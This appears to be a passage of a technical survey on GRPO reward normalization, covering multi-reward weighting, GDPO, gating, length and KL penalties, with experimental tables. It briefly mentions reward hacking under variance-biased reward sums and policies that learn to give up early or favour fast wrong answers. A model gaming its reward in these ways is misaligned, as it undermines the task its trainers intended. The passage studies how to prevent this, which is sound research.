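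Suppose a grader scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages. In larger groups, normalization preserves the relative spacing of the scores but not their absolute size. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the best answer gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same advantages as when one program passes and seven fail.

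*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that zoom into very large images, gives an example with a small penalty for each extra zoom. If all twelve answers in a group are correct and one uses an extra zoom, that answer's advantage is −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct has an advantage of −1. Training therefore pushes harder against the correct answer with an extra zoom than against the wrong answer.

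### Noisy graders and near-ties

A difference of 0.01 between scores may be entirely grader error. Suppose the grader's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.10, the error makes up 20 percent of the variance in the observed scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the error makes up 96 percent. GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same overall size. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that, for small disturbances, the same error in the scores distorts the normalized signal more as the group's spread shrinks.

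Random errors cancel over many groups, as they do with a pass-or-fail verifier, but a consistent bias does not. If a grader adds 0.01 to the scores of longer answers, length alone will determine the advantages among answers of equal quality.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in training models to recommend films. The model reads a request from Reddit and writes a list of 20 titles, and titles people suggested in their replies count as right answers. An earlier method, Rank-GRPO, scores the lists against one person's reply at a time. It compares eight lists position by position, so each position has its own advantage. The choice of reply accounted for 85 percent of the variance in these advantages.

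Averaging over the replies removes this noise but makes the rewards fractional. A title that one person in 40 named gets a reward of 0.025. If one list has this title in a given position and the other seven lists have titles there that nobody named, its advantage is +2.47 (using the standard deviation that divides by 7), the same as if all 40 people had named it.

The researchers describe the enlarged single vote as a worst case, not a typical outcome. One run with averaged rewards, on Llama-3.2-3B, diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. That run did not control list length, and Qwen3.5-2B trained normally on averaged rewards with such a control, so the failure cannot be attributed to the division alone.

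Dividing by the group's standard deviation even helped Qwen3.5-2B. The table shows recall, the percentage of people's suggested titles that appear in the model's list:

| Reward for a title | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Divided by the batch's |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who named it | 22.53 | 21.95 |
| 1 if anyone named it, otherwise 0 | 22.53 | 21.84 |

Li and colleagues chose the 0/1 reward because its standard deviation cannot become tiny. The drawback is that a title suggested by one person counts as much as one suggested by everybody.

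### What the remedies give up

The next table compares several treatments of a group of eight in which seven answers share one score. It shows the advantage of the remaining answer, assuming the rewards in the whole batch have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Seven answers; the eighth | Group's standard deviation | Batch's standard deviation | Floor of 0.1 on the divisor | Scores rounded to tenths |
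|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80; 0.81 | +2.65 | +0.04 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 0.84; 0.87 | +2.65 | +0.13 | +0.26 | +2.65 |
| 0; 1 | +2.65 | +4.38 | +2.65 | +2.65 |

With a batch-level scale, a reward difference of 0.01 has a hundredth of the weight of a difference of 1. But small differences matter on some prompts, and there they produce only small updates. Prompts with widely varying scores can also dominate the batch. When Li and colleagues considered rewarding each title by the number of people who named it, a few requests with many replies accounted for most of the variance.

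A floor on the divisor weakens updates only from groups whose rewards are nearly tied. A floor of 0.1 has no effect on pass-or-fail rewards in a group of eight, so it keeps GRPO's extra weight on rare successes. To set the floor, the designer has to know roughly how noisy the grader is, for example by having it score the same answers several times. A floor that is too high slows learning late in training, when good answers differ only slightly.

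Rounding turns many near-ties into silent groups, but near-ties that straddle a rounding boundary remain a problem. Scores of 0.84 and 0.87 round to 0.8 and 0.9, and the division then enlarges the difference as before. Rounding also discards real differences smaller than one step, though this loss can be minor. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiments, the three-level score kept nearly all the benefit of the finer one.

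A designer can also replace the standard deviation with a fixed constant, as *Plan-R1* (2025) does for a system that plans vehicle trajectories. There, groups with unsafe trajectories had more varied rewards than safe groups, so dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gave these safety-critical groups less weight. The choice of constant affects how strong the KL penalty is relative to the advantages. Removing the division without compensation shrinks the advantages, and the relatively stronger penalty can suppress learning.

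### How one reward dominates a sum

Many training runs add several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for style. With weights $w_k$ and rewards $r_k$, GRPO normalizes the total $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, and each answer's advantage is

$$A \;=\; \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_k - \bar{r}_k)}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the group's mean for reward $k$ and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the totals. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$, its typical contribution is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$. The weight alone does not determine a reward's influence.

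For example, suppose a designer gives correctness a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.5. Half the answers are correct, so correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. Style is scored from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 1 for style. If the two are uncorrelated, style accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the advantages, despite having half the weight.

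The balance between rewards also shifts during training. Once every answer has the right format, the format reward is the same for all of them and no longer affects the update. *MO-GRPO* (2025) links GRPO's bias toward high-variance rewards to reward hacking, and corrects the bias by reweighting each reward according to its variance. This avoided reward hacking in experiments with simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following.

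### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a similar correction. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, takes three steps:

1. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by that reward's standard deviation in the group.
2. It multiplies the results by the designer's weights and adds them up.
3. It normalizes the sums over the whole batch.

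The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Each group's sums already average zero, so this step in effect divides all of them by the same number.

The paper illustrates the method with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviations divide by the group size minus one, so two unequal values normalize to ±0.71 instead of ±1.

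| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | Subtract the mean only | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO gives the same advantage to an answer that is better in one respect as to an answer that is better in both. GDPO gives the answer that is better in both twice the advantage of the other.

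Liu and colleagues also count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. More distinct sets are not necessarily better, because a designer who adds two rewards has chosen to treat answers with equal totals as equally good, and GRPO preserves that equality.

GDPO does not always distinguish answers with equal total rewards either. In another example, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so each totals 1. The researchers expect nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the normalized rewards cancel exactly, leaving every advantage at zero, because the second reward is 1 minus the first.

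### Results for tools, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling experiment, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools in a required format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
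| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, possibly because the correctness scores span six points and the format scores only one. When all four answers in a group have the same correctness score, GRPO's division enlarges differences in format, while subtracting the mean alone leaves them small. If this explanation is right, enlarging a small component of the reward was useful here. The version without the division may also have needed a different learning rate.

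In the mathematics experiments, a response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks), tied in one and had lower accuracy in four. It also produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. Its largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4 percent with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8 percent, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy while GRPO lowered it. On the two larger models, the AIME gains over GRPO were 2.9 and 2.3 points, less than one problem is worth on a 30-problem test.

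In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on two rewards, one for the fraction of tests passed and one for programs that were both short and fully correct. GDPO's average pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs. On the Codeforces problems, GDPO reduced overlong answers from 16.9 to 13.6 percent and bugs from 2.5 to 1.8 percent compared with GRPO.

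### When separate normalization backfires

GDPO applies GRPO's division to every reward, so it can also enlarge a reward that barely varies. Suppose four of eight answers are correct. Seven answers have a style score of 0.80, and one of the wrong answers has 0.81. With equal weights, the advantages are:

| Answer | GRPO on the sum | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, style 0.80 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
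| Wrong, style 0.80 | −1.00 | −1.38 |
| Wrong, style 0.81 | −0.98 | +1.65 |

Under GDPO, a wrong answer gets the highest advantage in the group because of a style difference of 0.01. The batch step cannot correct this, since it divides every advantage by the same number. In this group, the wrong answer's advantage would be negative only if the weight on style were below 0.38. Setting a minimum for each reward's divisor would address the cause directly.

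Separate normalization also erases intended differences in scale. If a designer scores correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 so that correctness matters more, GDPO removes that priority. The designer has to restore it through the weights in the second step.

Even with equal weights, the same gain can count more in one reward than in another. With pass-or-fail rewards and very large groups, GDPO follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the arcsine objectives from the previous section, one for each reward. A small gain in a reward the policy already earns 99 percent of the time then counts about five times as much as the same gain in a reward it earns half the time. In groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.4.

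A simpler alternative is to measure each reward's typical spread under the starting policy and divide by that fixed number throughout training. This corrects an initial mismatch in scale without magnifying small differences between nearly tied rewards in a group. However, the number can become outdated as the policy changes.

### Gating an easy reward behind a harder one

Giving one reward more weight than another may not make a model prioritize it if the other is much easier to earn. In the mathematics runs, the models earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but the share of overlong answers hardly changed. On AIME, that share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

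Gating pays the easy reward only if the answer has earned the more important one. For a correctness reward of 1 and a length reward of $w$, a comparison of average rewards shows the difference. Let $p_s$ be the chance that a short answer is correct, and $p_l$ the chance that a long one is. Long answers have the higher average reward if

$$p_l - p_s > w \quad\text{without gating, or}\quad p_l > (1+w)\,p_s \quad\text{with gating.}$$

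Without gating, a weight of 0.5 makes long answers worthwhile only if they are 50 percentage points more accurate. Few problems meet that condition, which may explain why the moderate weights had so little effect. With gating and a weight of 1, a long answer only has to be twice as likely to be correct. On a problem that short answers solve 20 percent of the time and long ones 45 percent, gating favors the long answers.

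The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B with a length weight of 1. Each figure is the average over the five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Length reward paid for | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Correct short answers | 68.3% | 10.7% |
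| GDPO | Correct short answers | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Gating relaxed the length limit under both methods, but average accuracy rose only with GDPO. On AIME, GDPO reached 57.7 percent with gating and 53.1 percent without it, compared with 55.4 percent for the untrained model. Once the length reward was gated, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight could be used to control that share.

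The inequality shows that gating does not always force the model to maximize the more important reward first, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. If short answers are correct 30 percent of the time and long ones 45 percent, a gated reward with a weight of 1 still favors the short answers, by 0.60 to 0.45. A designer who wants accuracy to come first on such problems needs a smaller weight as well as the gate.

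Gating also removes the easy reward from every prompt that the policy cannot yet solve. This is a disadvantage if the policy has to learn the easy behavior first, such as a format the verifier needs to parse the answer. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts also now earns both rewards.

### Other tests of separate normalization

In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested normalizing each reward separately on language models that generate several tokens at once. They rewarded correct answers and speed, measured as tokens generated per pass through the network. On grade-school mathematics problems, normalizing only the sum, as GRPO does, made training noisier and slower and lowered the peak total reward, even though that total is what GRPO was optimizing.

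Even with separate normalization, training in these runs still reinforced fast wrong answers when all the answers in a group were wrong, because only the speed reward varied. Hu and colleagues therefore kept a prompt only if at least one answer was correct and the speeds differed by more than a set threshold. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed. The threshold also excludes groups where a tiny difference in speed would produce a full-sized advantage.

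Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without a verifier, using one reward for how many of the group's answers agreed and another for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Adding the rewards before normalization lowered accuracy and let the confidence reward dominate the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. Normalizing them separately restored the balance but did not make either reward a reliable measure of quality. Without an added penalty on a small share of tokens, the policy still degenerated around step 240.

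In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to image captioning, with graded rewards for correctness, completeness and language. They report better results than with ordinary GRPO. They also gated the language reward, counting it only if the caption's length was within a set range of the reference caption's. They preferred this to a penalty that grows with the difference in length, because such a penalty can push captions toward the reference length before the model has explored alternatives.

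### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

So far, each answer's rewards have mostly depended on that answer alone, but a diversity bonus depends on how much an answer differs from the others in its group. Changing one answer then changes the rewards of the others, and so changes the group mean that GRPO subtracts. The argument that a baseline does not change the expected update therefore no longer applies.

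The problem is easiest to see with two answers. Suppose they have quality scores $q_1$ and $q_2$, and both receive the same bonus $d$ for being different from each other. Subtracting the mean gives the first answer an advantage of

$$(q_1 + d) - \frac{(q_1 + d) + (q_2 + d)}{2} \;=\; \frac{q_1 - q_2}{2}$$

The bonus cancels, however large it is. Two different good answers get the same advantages as two copies of one good answer.

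In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive the general result for groups of size $G$. The gradient of the group's average reward gives equal weight to an answer's effect on its own reward and its effect on the other answers' rewards. When GRPO subtracts the group mean, it gives the effect on the others a weight of $-1/(G-1)$. GRPO therefore gives an answer more credit if it lowers the others' rewards, which is why the researchers compare GRPO to a tournament.

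For a bonus based on differences between pairs of answers, the two effects are equal. The true gradient therefore counts the bonus twice, while GRPO counts it $1 - 1/(G-1)$ times. The share that remains is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

This is 0 for two answers, one third for four and three sevenths for eight. It never reaches one half, however large the group.

GRPO also does not credit each answer only for its own bonus, which a designer might want. That would require ignoring the answer's effect on the others, but GRPO gives the others a negative weight at every group size. The identity holds for any reward that treats the other answers symmetrically, including the agreement reward of Joarder and colleagues and test weights that depend on how many programs in the group pass.

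Gao and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions. The reward was meant to make the model's answers match the distribution of human answers. They predicted that with two answers per question, GRPO would concentrate on the majority answer and end up worse than the untrained model, and the squared error did rise from 0.20 to 0.49. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, but doing so would not help with two answers, because it keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

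Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's mean reward:

$$A_i \;=\; G\,\big(\bar{r}_{\text{group}} - \bar{r}_{\text{group without } i}\big)$$

The trainer recomputes the remaining answers' rewards as if answer $i$ were not in the group. This needs no further model calls for bonuses based on pairs, but a grader that scores the whole set at once must be called $G$ more times. With only two answers, removing one leaves no pair to compare, so the trainer estimates the missing baseline from the rest of the batch. Team-GRPO reduced the error on GlobalOpinionQA to 0.08.

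If the designer adds a symmetric bonus to quality, multiplying the bonus by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$ restores the intended update in a group of $G$ answers. The factor is 3 for four answers and 7/3 for eight, but no factor works for two. If the reward instead multiplies quality by diversity, no factor is exact. In calculations by Gao and colleagues, the best setting still recovered an average of 89 percent of the optimal objective with four answers and 96 percent with eight, but only 11 percent with two.

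## Adding penalties for length and for drift from the starting model

Designers often subtract a small length penalty from a correctness reward to save tokens. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each loses 0.01 times the share of the token limit it uses. In this reward, length only breaks ties, since even the longest correct answer scores 0.99 and no wrong answer scores more than 0. The same description does not hold for GRPO's advantages.

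### When every answer has the same verdict

In a group whose answers are all correct, the weight on length has no effect. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, show this in two lines of algebra. Let every answer have the same correctness reward $c$, let answer $i$ have length $\ell_i$, and let $w$ be the weight on length. The group's mean reward is $c - w\bar{\ell}$ and its standard deviation is $w\sigma_\ell$, so

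$$\hat{A}_i \;=\; \frac{(c - w\ell_i) - (c - w\bar{\ell})}{w\,\sigma_\ell} \;=\; -\,\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the length penalty has a weight of 0.01 or 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. The weight of the penalty for extra zooms in *ViRA* cancels in the same way.

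Four wrong answers of those lengths get the same advantages. On problems the policy cannot yet solve, it therefore learns to give up sooner.

The weight matters in mixed groups. If half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5. With lengths that vary by a tenth of the limit and a weight of 0.01, length typically changes an advantage by 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.002. In a group where every answer gets the same verdict, the typical change is 1, or 500 times as large. Lowering the weight therefore reduces the pressure on length only in mixed groups. Without a length penalty, the advantages in the other groups would all be zero. Those groups made up 44 percent of groups of eight on the Big-Math problems.

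A comparison by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, fits this account. They tested an earlier penalty, which applies only to correct answers, at two weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length penalty | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
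| Penalty weight 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

A twentyfold difference in weight barely changed the length of answers on MATH-500, and even the small weight lowered accuracy there by 11 points. Accuracy did not drop like this on the harder AIME problems, which produce fewer all-correct groups. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to this particular penalty, which divides by the spread of lengths before GRPO does its own division. On easy prompts, where lengths are similar, a few extra tokens then count as a large deviation. GRPO's own division would have the same effect in an all-correct group.

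One remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all received the same verdict. *APR* (2026) points this out for all-correct groups. The filter has to compare verdicts. If it compares total rewards, it will keep nearly every group, because lengths almost always differ. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation, or not dividing at all, also ensures that the penalty's weight still controls how strongly the penalty affects training.

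### Correct answers with negative advantages

Subtracting the mean creates a separate problem. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it is short and 0.5 if it is long, and a group of eight answers has four short correct ones, three long correct ones and one wrong one. The mean reward is 0.6875.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
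| Short, correct | 4 | 1 | +0.3125 | +0.90 | +0.38 |
| Long, correct | 3 | 0.5 | −0.1875 | −0.54 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.6875 | −1.98 | −2.65 |

Training now makes the long correct answers less likely. To see when this happens in general, let $p$ be the share of correct answers, $\bar{r}_c$ their average reward, and $r$ the reward of one of them. If wrong answers earn 0, the group's mean is $p\,\bar{r}_c$, and

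$$r - p\,\bar{r}_c \;=\; (1-p)\,\bar{r}_c \;-\; (\bar{r}_c - r)$$

The first term is the credit for being correct in a group with some failures. The second is how much shorter the answer is than the average correct one. As the prompt gets easier, the first term shrinks to zero, and eventually any correct answer that is longer than average has a negative advantage.

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, proves the threshold for a two-level reward. Let a share $q$ of the correct answers be short and earn 1, while the long ones earn $1-\lambda$. The mean is $p\,[1-\lambda(1-q)]$, so long correct answers have negative advantages when

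$$p \;>\; \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}$$

With an even split and a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, which a group of eight passes when six answers are correct. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 raises the threshold to 95 percent, but it stays below 100 percent for any penalty above zero. *DRPO* (2025) gives an earlier example of this reversal, in which a length penalty lowers a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

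*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that wrong answers, which get a reward of zero, lower the length that correct answers are compared against, so correct answers are penalized too much for length. But this lowers the advantages of all correct answers in a group equally. It narrows the gap between correct and wrong answers but doesn't change how a long correct answer compares with a short one.

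A negative advantage for a long correct answer correctly reflects the designer's reward, which is higher for short correct answers. On this prompt, the policy can raise its average reward by replacing long correct answers with short ones. But making a long derivation less likely also weakens reasoning steps that harder problems may need, and the probability it loses may go to wrong answers.

Vollmer reports a decline that may have had this cause. He trained Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model, on mathematics and science. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 if they were no longer than the median correct answer in their group, and 0.5 if they were longer.

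| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond (science) | Median tokens, GPQA | HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of this stage | 35.9% | 978 | 12.1% |
| Step 40 | 43.9% | 1,122 | 36.4% |
| Step 50 | 41.4% | 1,002 | 42.4% |
| Step 78 | 34.3% | 676 | 24.2% |

By step 78, the average pass rate had risen past 56.7 percent, and more groups were above the two-thirds threshold. Vollmer argues that short answers alone cannot explain the decline, because the model did well with short answers at step 40. But this is one run, and each problem on the HMMT test is worth about three points. He found the flaw after the run had finished and did not rerun it with the fix, so his explanation of the decline is much less certain than the derivation.

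Vollmer's fix sets any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. In the group of eight, the long correct answers would get 0 instead of −0.54, while the others would keep their advantages. Training no longer directly lowers the probability of the long answers, though they can still lose probability as the short ones gain it. However, the advantages no longer add up to zero, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the stated reward. Vollmer trained three later specialist models with this clamp. One of them rose from 12.1 to 33.3 percent on HMMT, but he did not train a version without the clamp for comparison.

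Even with the clamp, GRPO's division cancels the length penalty's weight in an all-correct group, so the short answers still get full-sized positive advantages. Vollmer's trainer avoids this by dividing by a batch-wide scale.

### Charging only correct answers

A length penalty on every answer can make giving up score better than trying. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 times the share of the token limit used, and a serious attempt uses the whole limit and succeeds with probability $p$. The attempt earns $p - 0.3$ on average, while stopping immediately earns about 0, so trying is better only if it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time. The gating described in the previous section can also be applied to this penalty. If only correct answers are penalized, the attempt earns $0.7p$ on average, which is positive whenever $p > 0$.

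In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a length penalty on every answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8 to 68.0 percent, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 to 561 tokens. At step 400, accuracy was still 86.8 percent with 41 percent fewer tokens than at the start, so an experiment stopped there would have looked successful.

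Rewarding brevity only in correct answers removes the incentive to give up, and groups in which every answer is wrong still produce no learning signal. It does not change what happens in groups in which every answer is correct. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, one model ended at 84.4 percent accuracy with 2,255 tokens, and the other collapsed to 59.6 percent with 591.

Lee and colleagues also report that a length term for wrong answers causes collapse at a weight of just 0.01. That result is hard to interpret because their printed formula penalizes short wrong answers, while their text describes a penalty for long ones. The run with this term also ended at 65.8 percent, higher than the collapsed run without it.

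They attribute the collapses to advantages that grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but normalized advantages are bounded. In a group of 16, none can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. Cancellation is a simpler explanation, because the pressure to shorten stays at full strength however similar the lengths become.

### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a charge. In their method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), an answer with task reward $R$ and length $\ell$ earns

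$$\frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is a correct-only penalty in another form, since a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The difference appears with graded rewards, where a correct-only rule would need an arbitrary cutoff. Under GR³, length matters little for a poor answer and more for a good one.

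Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ using a short trial. They take the largest value at which an answer of average length with the highest task reward in its group has a nonnegative advantage in at least 99.9 percent of groups. Groups in which every answer has the highest reward but the lengths differ always fail this test, so the researchers discard these groups, which also removes the worst case of cancellation.

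For mathematics this gave $\alpha = 0.33$. Suppose most lengths are near the average. If half of a group is correct, a correct answer gets a negative advantage only when it is about five times as long as the average. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer gets one when it is just 27 percent longer than the average. The calibration therefore keeps the advantage positive for correct answers of typical length, but long correct answers can still get a negative advantage on easy prompts.

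For chat, where a reward model supplies the task reward, they used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, about 250 times smaller. This is probably because scores within a chat group are close together, so even a slight length factor can reverse their order. So a coefficient that works for pass-or-fail rewards can be far too strong for graded ones.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 46.9 percent on AIME 2025, using 8,582 tokens per answer. The same model trained with GRPO and no length penalty scored 44.7 percent, using 12,540 tokens. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the GR³ model used 32 percent fewer tokens than the GRPO model and scored 41.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent.

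### Changing the weight during training

LEAD normalizes correctness and length separately, as GDPO does, and applies the weights afterwards, so a small weight on length stays small when every answer in a group is correct. It also updates the weights at every step, giving more weight to whichever reward varies more relative to its average and is further from its maximum. During training, the weight on length fell from about 0.5 to about 0.07.

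The length reward is highest when an answer matches the average length of the correct answers to the same problem, and it is lower for longer or shorter answers. If a group has no correct answer, the method rewards longer answers, so the policy isn't encouraged to stop early on unsolved problems.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The ratios are the weights on correctness and length.

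| Method | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 51.9% |
| GRPO on the sum | 1:0 | 44.6% |
| GRPO on the sum | 4:1 | 47.9% |
| GRPO on the sum | 1:2 | 46.1% |
| LEAD with fixed weights | 1:0 | 50.6% |
| LEAD with fixed weights | 4:1 | 52.7% |
| LEAD | Adaptive | 53.4% |

The adaptive weights contributed little. They gained 0.6 points over the best fixed ratio, which is less than the variation of about 0.9 points in accuracy across repeated LEAD runs. LEAD scored six points higher than GRPO when neither used a length reward, because the two training setups differ in other ways, including the optimizer settings.

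GRPO lost seven points without any length reward. A likely cause is the 4,000-token limit on training answers, since the untrained model averaged more than 9,000 tokens on these benchmarks. Every method lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, and LEAD lowered it the least, from 68.2 to 65.2 percent. A token limit can act as a severe length penalty, so researchers should test the limit alone before they judge the penalty.

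The next table compares the designs by what they do in each kind of group:

| Design | Weight cancels in all-correct groups | All-wrong groups | Long correct answers pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on every answer | Yes | Favor short answers | Yes |
| Charge on correct answers | Yes | Silent | Yes |
| Vollmer's clamp | No, because of the batch-wide scale | Silent | No |
| GR³ | Trainer discards these groups | Silent with pass-or-fail rewards | Yes, mainly on easy prompts |
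| LEAD | No | Favor long answers | Yes, but weakly once the weight falls |

Of these methods, a length penalty applied only to correct answers, with a batch-wide scale and a clamp, is the simplest to add to an existing trainer. GR³ has better experimental support, with gains on several models and tasks.

### How a KL penalty depends on the reward scale

The reference model in a KL penalty is usually the model at the start of training. For one prompt, the policy maximizes

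$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL weight. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a multiplier $\mu$ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

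Only the ratio $R/\beta$ matters, which is why doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

With a reward of $a$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of passing by $e^{a/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model passes 1 percent of the time. With $a = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy passes 6.9 percent of the time. Either raising $a$ to 2 or lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 increases this to 35.5 percent.

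With the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* and a reward of 1, the odds of passing grow by a factor of about 72 billion, so the penalty hardly limits the final pass rate. But because all passing answers have the same reward, the penalty makes the best policy keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives a variety of correct answers.

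GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, $\sigma$, cancels a doubling of the reward and also makes the penalty's relative strength depend on the prompt. In a large group, the division multiplies the reward's part of the gradient by $1/\sigma$, so reward and penalty balance as they would with raw rewards and a KL weight of $\beta\sigma$. That weight is $0.5\beta$ at a pass rate of 50 percent and $0.22\beta$ at 5 percent, so the penalty restrains the policy less on prompts the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

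### KL in the reward or in the loss

A trainer can subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward or add it to the loss, which the optimizer minimizes. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why subtracting it from the reward causes problems under GRPO. An answer's penalty is $\beta$ times the sum of its tokens' log ratios, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and GRPO normalizes it together with the verdict. In an all-correct group, $\beta$ cancels as the length weight did, and drift alone determines the advantages. In a mixed group, differences in drift change the standard deviation and so rescale the verdict. GRPO also spreads the penalty equally over an answer's tokens, wherever the drift occurred.

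A charge in the loss avoids the normalization, so $\beta$ keeps its value. But the usual version looks at each token separately. An early token can lead the policy into text that the reference model would find very unlikely, and the usual version does not hold the early token responsible. Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO (Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization), normalizes the verdicts first and then charges each token for its own drift and all the drift that follows:

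$$\hat{A}_{i,t} \;=\; \hat{A}_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \ge t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j})}$$

Here each probability is for a token given the text before it. The table shows how often at least one of 16 answers was correct on AIME 2024:

| Model | No KL | KL in the reward | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.8% | Collapsed | 27.2% | 27.0% |
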